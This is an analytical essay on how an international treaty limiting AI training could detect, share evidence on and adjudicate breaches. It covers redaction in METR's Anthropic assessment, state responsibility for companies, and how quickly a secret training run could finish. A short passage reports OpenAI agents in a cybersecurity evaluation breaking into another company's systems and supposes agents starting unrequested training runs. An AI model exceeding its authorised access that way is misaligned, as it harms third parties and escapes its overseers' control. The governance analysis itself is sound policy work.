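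The OPCW published enough detail about the attacks on Ltamenah, including flight times and bomb fragments, for critics to dispute the evidence itself. It damaged its credibility more over Douma, where it kept an inspector's dissent out of its report and the dissent then leaked. Readers more readily accept that investigators must withhold a witness's name than that an organisation hid an internal disagreement.

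Members of the test ban treaty share seismic recordings, so their dispute over China's alleged test was mostly about what the signals meant. Sharing the recordings carries little risk because they reveal almost nothing about how a bomb works. Data on ozone-depleting chemicals are even less sensitive, but the Montreal Protocol still protects details that a party submits in confidence, since a figure for a single chemical could reveal the output of a country's only factory. The published totals were enough for scientists to notice that the atmosphere contained far more CFC-11 than governments' reports could account for.

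### What an AI inspector could give away

AI inspectors would handle secrets that are easier to steal than those nuclear inspectors handle. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, has the model itself, whereas learning how much enriched uranium a country has does not give anyone uranium. Training methods can be even harder to protect, because an expert may only need to remember one good idea. Some data centres also do military work, and their records could reveal what an army is planning.

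The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would give the agency many of these secrets. When a government reported a planned training run, it would have to submit all the training code and let the agency's staff examine the data under supervision, with a log of who looked at what. The agency could also demand copies of the model at any stage of training. The drafters want methods of checking chips to be "narrowly scoped when possible", but the reporting rule is very broad.

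*If Anyone Builds It* proposes that the agency keep information about declared training runs secret unless it determines that a run violated the treaty. The other parties could then judge the evidence themselves. The secrecy protects governments that comply, and sharing the evidence prevents a government from being condemned on the agency's word alone.

The rule has three weaknesses. Other governments would receive evidence only when the agency found a violation, so they would have to take every clean result on trust. A government that fears a rival's AI programme needs grounds for believing that the rival is complying, or it may start a secret programme of its own. The rule would also spread the most dangerous material. If a company broke the limit with a much better training method, the evidence might include that method, and every party would get it. Finally, the agency's determination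 triggers the disclosure before the Council has ruled, and the accused state could not get its secrets back if the agency turned out to be wrong.

Under the draft, inspectors who visit a suspected site may give the Council only information pertinent to the treaty. Reports on restricted research must keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible, and the Council can hold closed technical sessions on a dispute. The draft also cancels any employment contract that would stop a worker from reporting a violation, and protects that worker's identity. The agency might therefore have convincing evidence that it could not share even with the Council, because the details would reveal who had supplied it.

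Under the November agreement, the American and Chinese governments would both see everything the technical body learned, so each would have good grounds for believing or rejecting a finding. Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. The Chinese government could see what inspectors had learned about an American company whose closest foreign competitors are Chinese.

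### Tests that answer only yes or no

A machine can sometimes check compliance with a rule without showing anyone the evidence. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from weapons without revealing how the weapons were designed. Equipment behind an "information barrier" would measure the plutonium, compare the results with agreed thresholds, and show inspectors only a green or red light.

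Both sides have to trust such a device. The owner of the plutonium worries that it secretly records more than it shows, and the inspector worries that the owner has rigged it to show green. One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which one to take apart.

An AI version could be a sealed computer in a data centre that reads the training records, adds up the operations performed and reports only whether the total is below 10²⁴ FLOP. It could rerun short segments of the training to check that the records were genuine. Nobody outside would have to see the code, the data or the model.

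Cryptographers are working on a method that needs no sealed box. In November 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve, described in its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). A company first commits to a particular model in a way that prevents it from switching to another later. It can then attach to each response a mathematical proof that this model produced it. The researchers suggest that such proofs could help verify whether companies comply with requirements to slow AI development.

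The proofs still add a lot of overhead. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts it at 70 to 95 times. An inspector could reduce the total by demanding proofs for only a few randomly chosen responses, as long as the company had to commit to its model before it knew which ones. But a proof that a certain model wrote an answer does not establish how much computing went into training that model, or what the company's other chips were doing.

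Yes-or-no tests also work only for rules that a machine can apply, such as a FLOP limit. They can't check compliance with a ban on research that brings superintelligence closer. Repeated tests can also reveal secret information. If inspectors could choose a new threshold each time, ten answers could narrow a secret number to about a thousandth of its possible range, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A treaty should therefore fix the questions in advance.

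The biggest drawback of a test that reports only whether a breach has occurred is that nobody can check the reasons for its result. If a test wrongly signals a breach one time in a hundred, inspectors who run it at 300 compliant data centres should expect about three false alarms. Each accused government would insist that the test was faulty, and a council that had seen only the result could not tell whether the government was right. A signal of a breach is a good reason to let a few people look at the underlying records, but a poor basis for declaring a breach.

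### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A recent assessment of one company suggests how people react to a finding when they can't see the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave it internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase.

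According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and state whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

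METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more serious, because readers have to trust METR's judgment about what ambiguous data mean, as well as its accuracy in reporting them.

Some readers assumed that the missing evidence was alarming, though a sceptic could just as easily assume that it was weak. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than it was allowed to make. He also noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, even though one of the main conclusions was that METR had found none that would stop research from accelerating further. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

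A British parliamentary committee also asked for the full report. In a letter of 4 December 2026, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing commercial secrets, but said Anthropic could still show them to the committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also said the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. Outsiders can't easily judge whether that concern is justified here, because the same redaction can both protect a company's profits and slow a dangerous race.

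The terms of access matter as well as the amount. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication of an October review of another part of its safety case. Anthropic made no redactions to that review, but the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report. In November METR had a clearer right to tell readers about redactions and much deeper access. Far more was removed from the published text, as will usually happen when inspectors see more secret material.

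Redaction rights did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is some evidence of METR's independence, but readers can't judge from it whether METR was right.

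Six weeks before the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR described the problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She accepts that outside scientists must trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not have to trust their judgment on difficult questions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one. She concedes that some redactions are unavoidable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company relies on evaluators instead of publishing everything because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

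The parallel with a treaty is imperfect because Anthropic volunteered for the assessment and had the final say over what to remove. A treaty should not give an accused state that power, because the state could use it to delete the evidence against itself.

### Ways to share part of the evidence

The best compromise depends on whose secret the evidence is. If the evidence is the accused state's own training records, that state already knows what they contain, and the difficulty is convincing everyone else. If the evidence comes from another government's spies, the accused state may be unable to see it.

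**A cleared panel** of a few experts, vetted and sworn to secrecy, could read the accused state's records on the state's premises, much as IAEA inspectors can examine sensitive designs. The panel would then publish whether the records supported the secretariat's finding, along with any dissents. It would need members from rival states, because a Chinese expert who confirmed that an American company had complied would persuade Beijing far more than a Swiss expert could. But the Chinese expert would also take home knowledge of the company's work. That risk is smallest for records of chip and electricity use, and greatest for training code. The panel would also be of little use if its members split along national lines.

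**Graded disclosure** gives some readers more of the evidence than others. The public could learn which rule the state had broken, by roughly how much, and what standard of proof the secretariat had used. All parties could also see dates, locations and numbers of chips. Council members could see detailed records of computing work, and only the panel would see code. The weights would never leave the site. Byrne's request to Anthropic was similar, since he asked for access for a committee, not for publication. But a council of 15 governments has many officials who could leak, and some of those governments would want the information for their own AI programmes.

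A simpler arrangement is **a public summary with a sealed annex**. METR's practice offers a useful rule for the summary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. METR (2026) also saw the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, and discussed the redactions in its review. A treaty could require a similar statement about redactions with every finding. An official independent of both the secretariat and the accused state could rule on disputed redactions within a few days.

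The secretariat could also publish a digital fingerprint of the annex, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. When it released the annex years later, readers could confirm that nobody had rewritten it. Delayed publication suits AI because training methods go out of date quickly, and a secret worth billions today may be common knowledge in five years. However, it does not help a government deciding now whether to support sanctions.

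If an accuser relies on secret intelligence, a confidential tribunal should hear it. Britain has used special advocates in some national security cases since the late 1990s. These lawyers see the secret evidence and challenge it on behalf of the accused person, but generally cannot discuss it with that person afterwards. In 2009, in *A and Others v United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights held that this is fair only if the accused learns enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. A tribunal for an AI agreement could apply the same minimum, so that a state accused of hiding a data centre would have to be told roughly where and when it had allegedly done so, even if it never learned who had reported it.

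A tribunal also needs a way to deal with a party that withholds evidence from the judges. In a 1999 WTO dispute over aircraft subsidies, Canada withheld financial documents even though the panel had adopted special rules to protect business secrets. The Appellate Body held that a panel may draw adverse inferences from such a refusal. A tribunal under an AI agreement could do the same if it had secure premises, because a state that could safely show its records to three judges would have little excuse for withholding them. The judges could then publish their ruling and as much of their reasoning as secrecy allowed. Other governments would still have to trust the judges, but the judges would have heard both sides.

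## When the breach is the work of a private AI developer

Treaties bind the states that join them, but companies train most of the leading AI models. Even if judges saw a company's secret records and established beyond doubt that it had trained a model above a treaty's limit, they could still have no grounds for finding its government in breach. A council therefore needs a rule that connects the company's act to the state.

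### When a company's act counts as the state's

Under the general rule in the International Law Commission's (2001) articles on state responsibility, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct breaks one of its obligations and is attributable to it, meaning that the conduct is treated as the state's own. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice treats many of them as customary law, which binds all states.

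The acts of any government body, from a ministry to a town council, count as acts of the state, even if the national government has no legal power over that body. A training run at a provincial government's laboratory would therefore be the state's act. Private conduct normally counts as the state's only in three situations.

Under Article 5 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the law empowers the company to do work that governments normally do. The Commission gives the examples of private prison guards and airlines that carry out immigration checks. An AI developer's conduct would not automatically count just because the state owns the company.

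Under Article 8, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the company was acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, but not for everything the contras did. A general relationship of dependence and support was not enough. The criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later applied a looser test of "overall control", which still required more than providing money and equipment.

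Under Article 11, a state can make private conduct its own by acknowledging and adopting it. Students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, and Iran's leaders then endorsed the occupation. The Court held that this endorsement made the occupation an act of the state.

Subsidies, defence contracts and cheap electricity would not make a company's training run the government's act, but a secret order to carry it out would. A government that seized an illegal model and used it, instead of destroying it, might be adopting the run as its own. If the run were not the government's act, the company could do what the treaty forbids its government to do, and the state would be in breach only if the treaty gave it some further duty.

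### A duty to make an effort

One solution is a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable measures to stop private actors from causing harm. A leading precedent is *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The Pacific island state of Nauru had proposed requesting it because it wanted to sponsor a company to mine the international seabed but feared liability it could not afford.

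The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives states a "responsibility to ensure" that the companies they sponsor obey its seabed mining rules. Judges interpreting the convention held that a state must make its best possible efforts to do this but is not liable for every violation. Riskier activities require more effort, and the standard can rise as knowledge improves.

The International Court of Justice took the same approach to greenhouse gases in an advisory opinion of July 2025. It said that the breach is the state's own failure to regulate. Some governments had argued that companies' emissions were not attributable to states, but the court answered that the question therefore "does not arise". A state needs laws, administrative procedures and enforcement, and must keep checking that they work. It must also seek out the scientific information it needs to judge the danger, and may not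 delay preventive action just because the science is uncertain.

Advisory opinions are not binding, and this one concerned environmental harm, so an AI treaty would have to state the duty expressly. On liability, its drafters should follow the general law, under which a state can be responsible for a breach that harmed nobody, rather than the seabed rules, under which a sponsoring state is liable only if its failure caused damage. The general law suits AI limits better because they are meant to stop a dangerous model before it does damage.

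### A duty to legislate and punish

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to ban people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do, and to make such acts crimes. Members must apply these criminal laws to their citizens abroad, and may not permit banned activities anywhere under their control. They must also inform the OPCW of the measures they have taken.

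It is easy to check whether a state has passed the necessary law. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 but did not pass its implementing act until October 1998, and no one had to inspect a factory to see the delay. Scher and colleagues cite this act as a precedent for governments restricting private industry to meet treaty commitments. But it is harder to tell whether a state enforces its law. A state could ban large training runs, hire only two inspectors to enforce the ban, and still claim to have met its obligations.

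### Direct responsibility

Article VI of the *Outer Space Treaty* of 1967 goes furthest in making states responsible for private conduct. It covers "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out. It also requires private space activities to have a state's authorisation and continuing supervision.

The clause came from the Soviet Union, which had originally wanted to ban private space activity. The American delegate readily accepted it with one small change of wording. The clause matters far more now because companies carry out about 70 per cent of launches, according to law scholar Jack Wright Nelson's article *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025).

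Nelson describes two readings of the clause. On the traditional reading, which matches what states do in practice, a state is responsible for all its nationals' space activities as if they were its own. On the other reading, "national activities" are only those attributable to the state under the general rules, and the state only has to authorise and supervise purely private missions.

Nelson expects the two readings to lead to similar results, because a state may not authorise what the treaty forbids and should notice violations if it supervises properly. But the results could differ if a company hid its activity from a competent supervisor. The state would be responsible under the traditional reading, while under the narrower one it could argue that it had supervised as well as anyone could expect. An AI treaty that used the phrase "national activities" would raise the same dispute.

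### One secret training run under each rule

Suppose a company tells inspectors that its 1,600 H100 chips are answering users' questions with an existing model, but secretly uses them to train a new one. The training run uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit in both AI drafts. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of these chips need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, so 1,600 would finish this run in about three weeks. Two months later, an employee informs the government, which had not known about the run, and the government promptly tells the treaty body.

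| Rule in the treaty | What the council must find | The government's best defence |
|---|---|---|
| No special clause | The state ordered, controlled or adopted the run, or the company was exercising public authority | The company acted on its own |
| Due diligence | The government did less than it reasonably could have to prevent or detect the run | It had good laws and inspectors, and the company deceived them |
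| Duty to legislate and punish | The law did not ban the run, or the government failed to prosecute | The ban was in force and prosecutors have charged the company |
| Direct responsibility | The run exceeded the limit and the company was one for which the state answers | The measurement is wrong, or another state is responsible |

A duty of due diligence would be the hardest for the council to judge. It would have to decide whether inspectors had checked the company's account against its electricity use, whether they had ignored earlier warnings, and whether a government with those resources should have caught a three-week run. Most of the evidence would be in the accused government's own files. In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina failed to prove that Uruguay had breached a duty of this kind, even though the mill was plainly visible. Council members could also honestly disagree about what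 was reasonable, which would give the government's allies an easy excuse to vote no.

The council might also doubt that the government had known nothing. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice inferred from Albania's close watch over its coast that Albania must have known about the mines there. The council could reason the same way about a government with inspectors stationed in the data centre.

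Under direct responsibility, the council would only have to check whether the measured total exceeded the limit and whether the state was responsible for the company. The government probably could not plead force majeure, the defence that events beyond its control made compliance impossible. Under Article 23 of the Commission's articles, this defence is not available to a state that has assumed the risk of such an event, and a state that agrees to be responsible for its companies has probably assumed the risk that one of them will cheat.

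However, a government that the company had deceived would get the same verdict as one that had helped it. Any government that discovered an illegal run would also have a reason to hide it, because reporting it would mean admitting a breach. Under a due diligence standard, prompt reporting would be part of the government's defence.

The Montreal Protocol suggests that a strict rule need not discourage reporting if the consequences are mild. Israel, for example, reported its own excess use of refrigerants. Admitting to an illegal AI model would be much more embarrassing. Drafters could still make the training run itself the breach and let the penalty depend on the government's conduct. The government might face no penalty if it reported the run within three days of learning about it, secured the model's weights and prosecuted the company.

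Another compromise would keep due diligence but reverse the burden of proof. Once the secretariat had established that the run took place, the council would presume that the government had been careless unless the government showed otherwise. The treaty would have to state this presumption clearly, because in the seabed opinion ITLOS refused to presume even that a state's failure had caused the damage done by the company it sponsored.

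### What "prohibit and prevent" requires

Article I of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction. The November agreement uses the same words. "Prohibit" is fairly clear, since a state can do that by passing a law. "Prevent" could mean either guaranteeing that no company ever develops superintelligence or making every reasonable effort to stop companies from developing it.

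In a 2007 judgment on the genocide at Srebrenica, the International Court of Justice held that the Genocide Convention's duty to "prevent" genocide requires states to use all means reasonably available to them, but does not require them to succeed.

A council would more likely treat "prevent" as a duty of due diligence than as a guarantee, but it would set the standard very high because the agreement describes the danger as human extinction. Scher and colleagues give some support to a stricter reading when they write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", and that the agreement must stop companies from creating it by accident. But the aim of preventing genocide is just as absolute, and the Court did not demand a guarantee there.

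Other wording in the November agreement also suggests a duty of effort. Each party "ensures" that large groups of chips are in declared facilities, and the seabed judges read that verb as requiring effort. Each party also agrees not to "permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the FLOP limits. In ordinary language, a government does not permit something that a company has hidden from it. The council would therefore still face an argument about whether the government had tried hard enough, even though the numerical limits are exact.

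A state also does not breach a duty to prevent an event until the event occurs, under Article 14 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. A government with incompetent inspectors would therefore not be in breach of this duty until a company exploited their failings to do what the government was supposed to prevent.

The agreement's most useful clause for the secret run is a narrower one that requires a party that discovers a run above the limits to report it to the technical body and halt it if it is still going. The council could judge compliance with it from a few dates and documents. If the drafters want the run itself to be a breach, they could add a sentence making each party responsible for any run above the limits within its jurisdiction, whoever carries it out.

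### A company whose computers stand in another country

An American company might train a model in a data centre in Brazil, on chips rented from a Japanese cloud provider. The United States could say that the training run took place abroad, and Brazil could say that it had no way of knowing what a foreign customer was computing. Both drafts refer to each party's "borders and jurisdictions", which arguably covers both governments, since a state can regulate its own companies abroad as well as activities on its territory. But that wording doesn't settle how responsibility would be divided between them.

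In seabed mining, a company that has the nationality of one state but is controlled by another state or its nationals may need both states as sponsors. The tribunal held that both sponsors are then jointly and severally liable, so a claimant can demand full compensation from either. The climate opinion likewise allows an injured state to hold one wrongdoer responsible without pursuing the others. An AI council with the same power could rule against one government without first dividing the blame.

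The treaty could still give the two governments different tasks. The host country can inspect the building and cut off the power, so it could be responsible for the chips and how their operators use them. The company's home country can question and prosecute its executives, so it could be responsible for the accuracy of the company's declarations. The treaty would need to mention companies expressly, because the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to extend their criminal law abroad only to individuals.

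According to the International Court of Justice, due diligence demands more of states with greater resources. This is fair to poor countries, but it gives AI developers a reason to build data centres where governments have few inspectors. The Seabed Disputes Chamber worried that mining companies would seek out sponsoring states "of convenience" in the same way. It held that the general responsibilities apply equally to rich and poor states, though it let the duty of precaution vary with a state's capabilities. An AI treaty could set minimum checks for any country that hosts a large group of chips, and help governments that cannot afford them.

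A company could also divide one run among several countries. If it did 4 × 10²³ FLOP in each of five countries, the total would be 2 × 10²⁴, twice the limit, but no host would see a run above the limit. Each part would still be 40 times the size above which governments must report a run in advance, so all five hosts should have noticed and reported their parts. The treaty body would then have to recognise the five reported runs as parts of one run.

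### Acts of AI agents that nobody ordered

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can do things that neither a company nor a government intended. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An agent could also rent chips and start a training run above a treaty limit without being asked to.

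The Commission's articles on private conduct refer to persons, groups and entities, and an AI agent does not clearly fit any of these terms. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper on agents designed to refuse actions that would break a treaty, proposes attributing their acts to the states that deploy them. This would mean reading the 2001 articles in light of new technology. The paper rejects legal personhood for agents as unnecessary and possibly harmful. Its proposal fits the existing rule that a state answers for its officials even when they exceed their instructions. Without such attribution, a government could escape responsibility by delegating work to software.

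The article does not cover agents that private companies deploy. The simplest approach is to treat such an agent as the company's tool and its acts as the company's own. Under due diligence, the council would then ask whether the government had required developers to contain their agents, log their actions and be able to shut them down. A government could once have argued that an agent's behaviour was unforeseeable, but that argument is weak after a public incident. The seabed judges held that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

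Under direct responsibility, nobody's intention would matter. The November agreement's definition of a training run already covers any computation that optimises an AI's parameters, whoever or whatever started it. But the agreement's presumption that an illegal run aims at superintelligence would make little sense if no person had planned the run, and the ban on permitting "any entity" to exceed the limits may not cover an AI agent. Drafters could assign a run started by an agent to the company that deployed the agent or, if nobody can identify that company, to the operator of the chips. The council could then always hold a company responsible, and through it a state.

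## Which design could handle an AI breach

A treaty that holds a state responsible for every training run on its territory can still fail if the run ends before anyone acts. A hypothetical case shows how much time each design would have. In it, satellite images and power data suggest that a data centre in the United States or China is hosting an undeclared training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in both MIRI drafts. No treaty body has faced such a case, so the calculations and predicted outcomes are inferences from each regime's rules. Claims from the literature are attributed to their sources by name.

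### A run that takes three days

If the data centre has 10,000 H100 chips, it can perform 10²⁴ operations in about 70 hours, just under three days. Each chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, but this estimate assumes 40 per cent of that speed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Together they perform 10,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4, or about 4 × 10¹⁸, operations a second. For their cost estimates, Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast. Under those assumptions, the run would take 28 hours.

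The next table assumes that a rival complains the moment the run starts, which is the best case for inspectors. It also includes a run ten times larger on the same chips, which takes 29 days.

| Time since the complaint | What the rules require by then | Run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Run of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 hours | AI drafts: the accused acknowledges the complaint | 51% done | 5% done |
| 96 hours | Test ban treaty: the Council votes on an inspection | Finished 26 hours ago | 14% done |
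| 5 days | AI drafts: the accused explains itself | Finished 2 days ago | 17% done |
| 6 days | Test ban treaty: inspectors arrive | Finished 3 days ago | 21% done |
| 10 days | Chemical Weapons Convention: the accused answers a request for clarification | Finished a week ago | 34% done |

The same chips could complete 155 consecutive runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in the 454 days between the IAEA Board's finding against Iran and its referral.

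An accuser could save some time under the draft from If Anyone Builds It, because Article X lets a party request an inspection without waiting for an explanation. If a party made the request as the run began, the council approved it within a day, and the government opened the site 24 hours later, inspectors would arrive with two-thirds of the run complete. A real request would come later, because someone has to notice the activity first. Inspectors would therefore usually find a finished model, and their urgent task would be to stop anyone copying or using it.

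A smaller cluster gives inspectors more time but is harder to find. The run takes 29 days with 1,000 chips and about 292 days with 100. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, roughly as much as the smallest site that satellites reliably reveal. They cite a test in which software recognised every data centre above that size and missed every one below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if its operator tried to hide it.

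Satellites also show only the building. Power data can show that a site is busy, but power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). No published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training this way. Software that also uses network and chip data has recognised training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has tested it systematically against operators trying to fool it. An accuser might therefore begin with little more than proof that a data centre is large and busy.

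The time a council has to decide also depends on the limit chosen. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The 10,000 chips would need eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. A high limit would give a council plenty of time, but would also permit far more powerful models.

### Where AI differs from the precedents

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress how poorly the model fits. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI develops faster than institutions can respond, and private companies do much of the work. Many of the works advise against copying any single institution, and several propose combining parts of different ones.

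The nuclear inspection system mainly checks countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agreement would mainly have to check the two strongest countries, which are also the best able to ignore it. In July 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) put the American lead over China at about seven months. A dispute as slow as the IAEA's with Iran would outlast that lead, so a government that stopped its own work while waiting for a verdict could fall behind.

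The limits may also change from year to year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that pace, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years. A single invention can lower the requirement faster, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did when it cut the requirement about sevenfold. Such gains would be a reason to lower the limits, but Finke expects limits to rise in stages as AI becomes safer, so they could move in either direction. The Montreal Protocol's limits also change, but on a schedule that governments know years ahead. An AI council could have to judge last year's training run after the limit had changed, so the treaty should specify that the limit in force when the run began applies.

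Physical evidence tends to last. Inspectors found uranium particles in Iran years after the work that left them, and chemists matched sarin from Ltamenah to Syria's declared stockpile. But an AI operator can delete training records in minutes. The records an innocent company would need to clear itself also contain its most valuable secrets.

The damage may also be permanent. A country that uses too much refrigerant one year can use less the next, but a trained model can fit on a portable drive, and nobody can be sure of having destroyed every copy. A government that shares the MIRI researchers' fear of extinction will tolerate many false alarms to prevent one real breach. Other governments will not, and Hatz notes that AI's risks have produced no international consensus comparable to the reaction after Hiroshima.

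### The scenario under each design

The table applies each regime's existing rules to the suspected run, as if they covered AI. The last column is a judgment about how useful the result would be against a major power.

| Design | What would happen | Who could block a result | What it would be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board | Staff report what they could not verify, and the Board votes, perhaps after months | Opponents who match the yes votes, or 12 of 35 members who stay away | A respected finding, but the accused could veto sanctions in the Security Council |
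| OPCW team and Council | Investigators publish who did it and why they think so, and the Council sets a deadline | 14 of 41 members, by voting no or abstaining | A strong public record and a possible loss of voting rights |
| Test ban treaty | All members see the data and vote on an inspection within four days | 22 of 51 members | Good facts if the records survive, but no conclusion from the staff |
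| Montreal Protocol committee | The committee asks for an explanation and a plan | The accused, by withholding data | Useful for an honest mistake, but weak against a denial |
| Security Council panel | Experts investigate until their mandate ends | The accused, by vetoing the mandate | Little after a veto, apart from reports already published |
| International court | Judges may issue an interim order within weeks and a judgment within years | The accused, by refusing jurisdiction | The most authoritative answer, but far too late to stop the run |
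| AI council of 15 | Members vote on an inspection and then on a breach | Eight members on the stricter reading of the rules, or six who stay away | Considerable political weight if rivals and allies agree |
| AI council of two | The accuser and the accused try to agree | The accused | No verdict, though both governments see the same data |
| Certification scheme | Reviewers assess the national regulator, and other countries can restrict trade | Governments unwilling to lose trade | Effective against lax oversight, but blind to military projects |

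### The case for and against four approaches

Supporters of a broad council with majority votes want to stop powerful states from protecting themselves. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that states with nuclear weapons or a veto can shield themselves and their allies from referral, and recommends that AI governance include mechanisms to prevent this. A council that can outvote any member is one such mechanism, but getting the accused state to comply after the vote is difficult. Finke argues that if great powers have no technical means of halting each other's AI work, they will comply mainly to protect their reputations. A finding supported by the accused state's friends would damage its reputation, but a vote that splits along alliances might do little damage.

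The argument for letting the leading powers judge breaches for themselves is that they distrust each other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes the American vice president, JD Vance, wondering whether China would keep going if the United States paused. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. This design would be fast in the scenario, because the rival would not have to wait for a vote. But every other country would have to choose which government to believe.

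The two governments would also need a response between complaining and attacking. To discourage withdrawal, Scher and colleagues suggest "killswitches" that would let either country permanently shut off the other's chip clusters. Such switches could also stop the suspected run within minutes. However, an official in either country who misread a power graph could permanently disable one of the other's data centres, and that country might retaliate before anyone had checked the facts.

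Automatic triggers would take the first decision away from governments. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking the digital licences that chips need to operate, or making chips deactivate when they reach a FLOP cap. Ansari describes a design in which a chip without a valid licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. At that speed the three-day run would take 292 days. In the strictest version, a shutdown would go ahead unless governments voted to stop it, much as a WTO ruling is adopted unless members reject it.

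This is the only approach fast enough to interrupt the run reliably, but the technology is years away. Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. No prototype exists of a system that would require several governments to approve a training run. A cap on the number of operations would not be enough either, because each of the 10,000 chips performs 10²⁰ operations in 70 hours whether it is training a new model or answering users' questions, so a cap that stopped the training would also stop the answering.

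There is also a reason to keep people involved. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends investigating when there is reason to suspect a violation, and taking enforcement action only if the investigation confirms it. Ansari adds that many states would refuse to let anyone abroad switch off their chips, because whoever could do so would have enormous political leverage.

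One argument for starting with a facilitative committee is that most alarms will have innocent causes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a series of responses to ambiguous evidence, beginning with a request for clarification. If that fails, inspectors concentrate on the suspicious site, then ask for more intrusive access than the rules normally allow. The paper also cites a study of arms control that found standing commissions of experts helpful for clearing up misunderstandings and technical violations. A company that filed its report late would have little reason to hide the mistake from such a body.

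The Montreal Protocol's success may not carry over, however. *Decisions at the end of the world* (2026), a study of the Antarctic Treaty, cites the argument that high compliance may only show that governments promised little. Giving up a refrigerant that has substitutes is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the lead in AI. The Protocol's procedure would also give the accused state three months to reply, and the data centre could complete 30 runs in that time.

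### Combining a committee, a pause and a council

Each of these approaches suits a different part of the problem, so drafters could give each a separate job. The following sketch borrows from several regimes but is not a proposal from the literature. A committee would handle reporting failures. Certain technical findings by the secretariat would automatically trigger a pause. A council would decide whether a state had broken the treaty and what should happen next.

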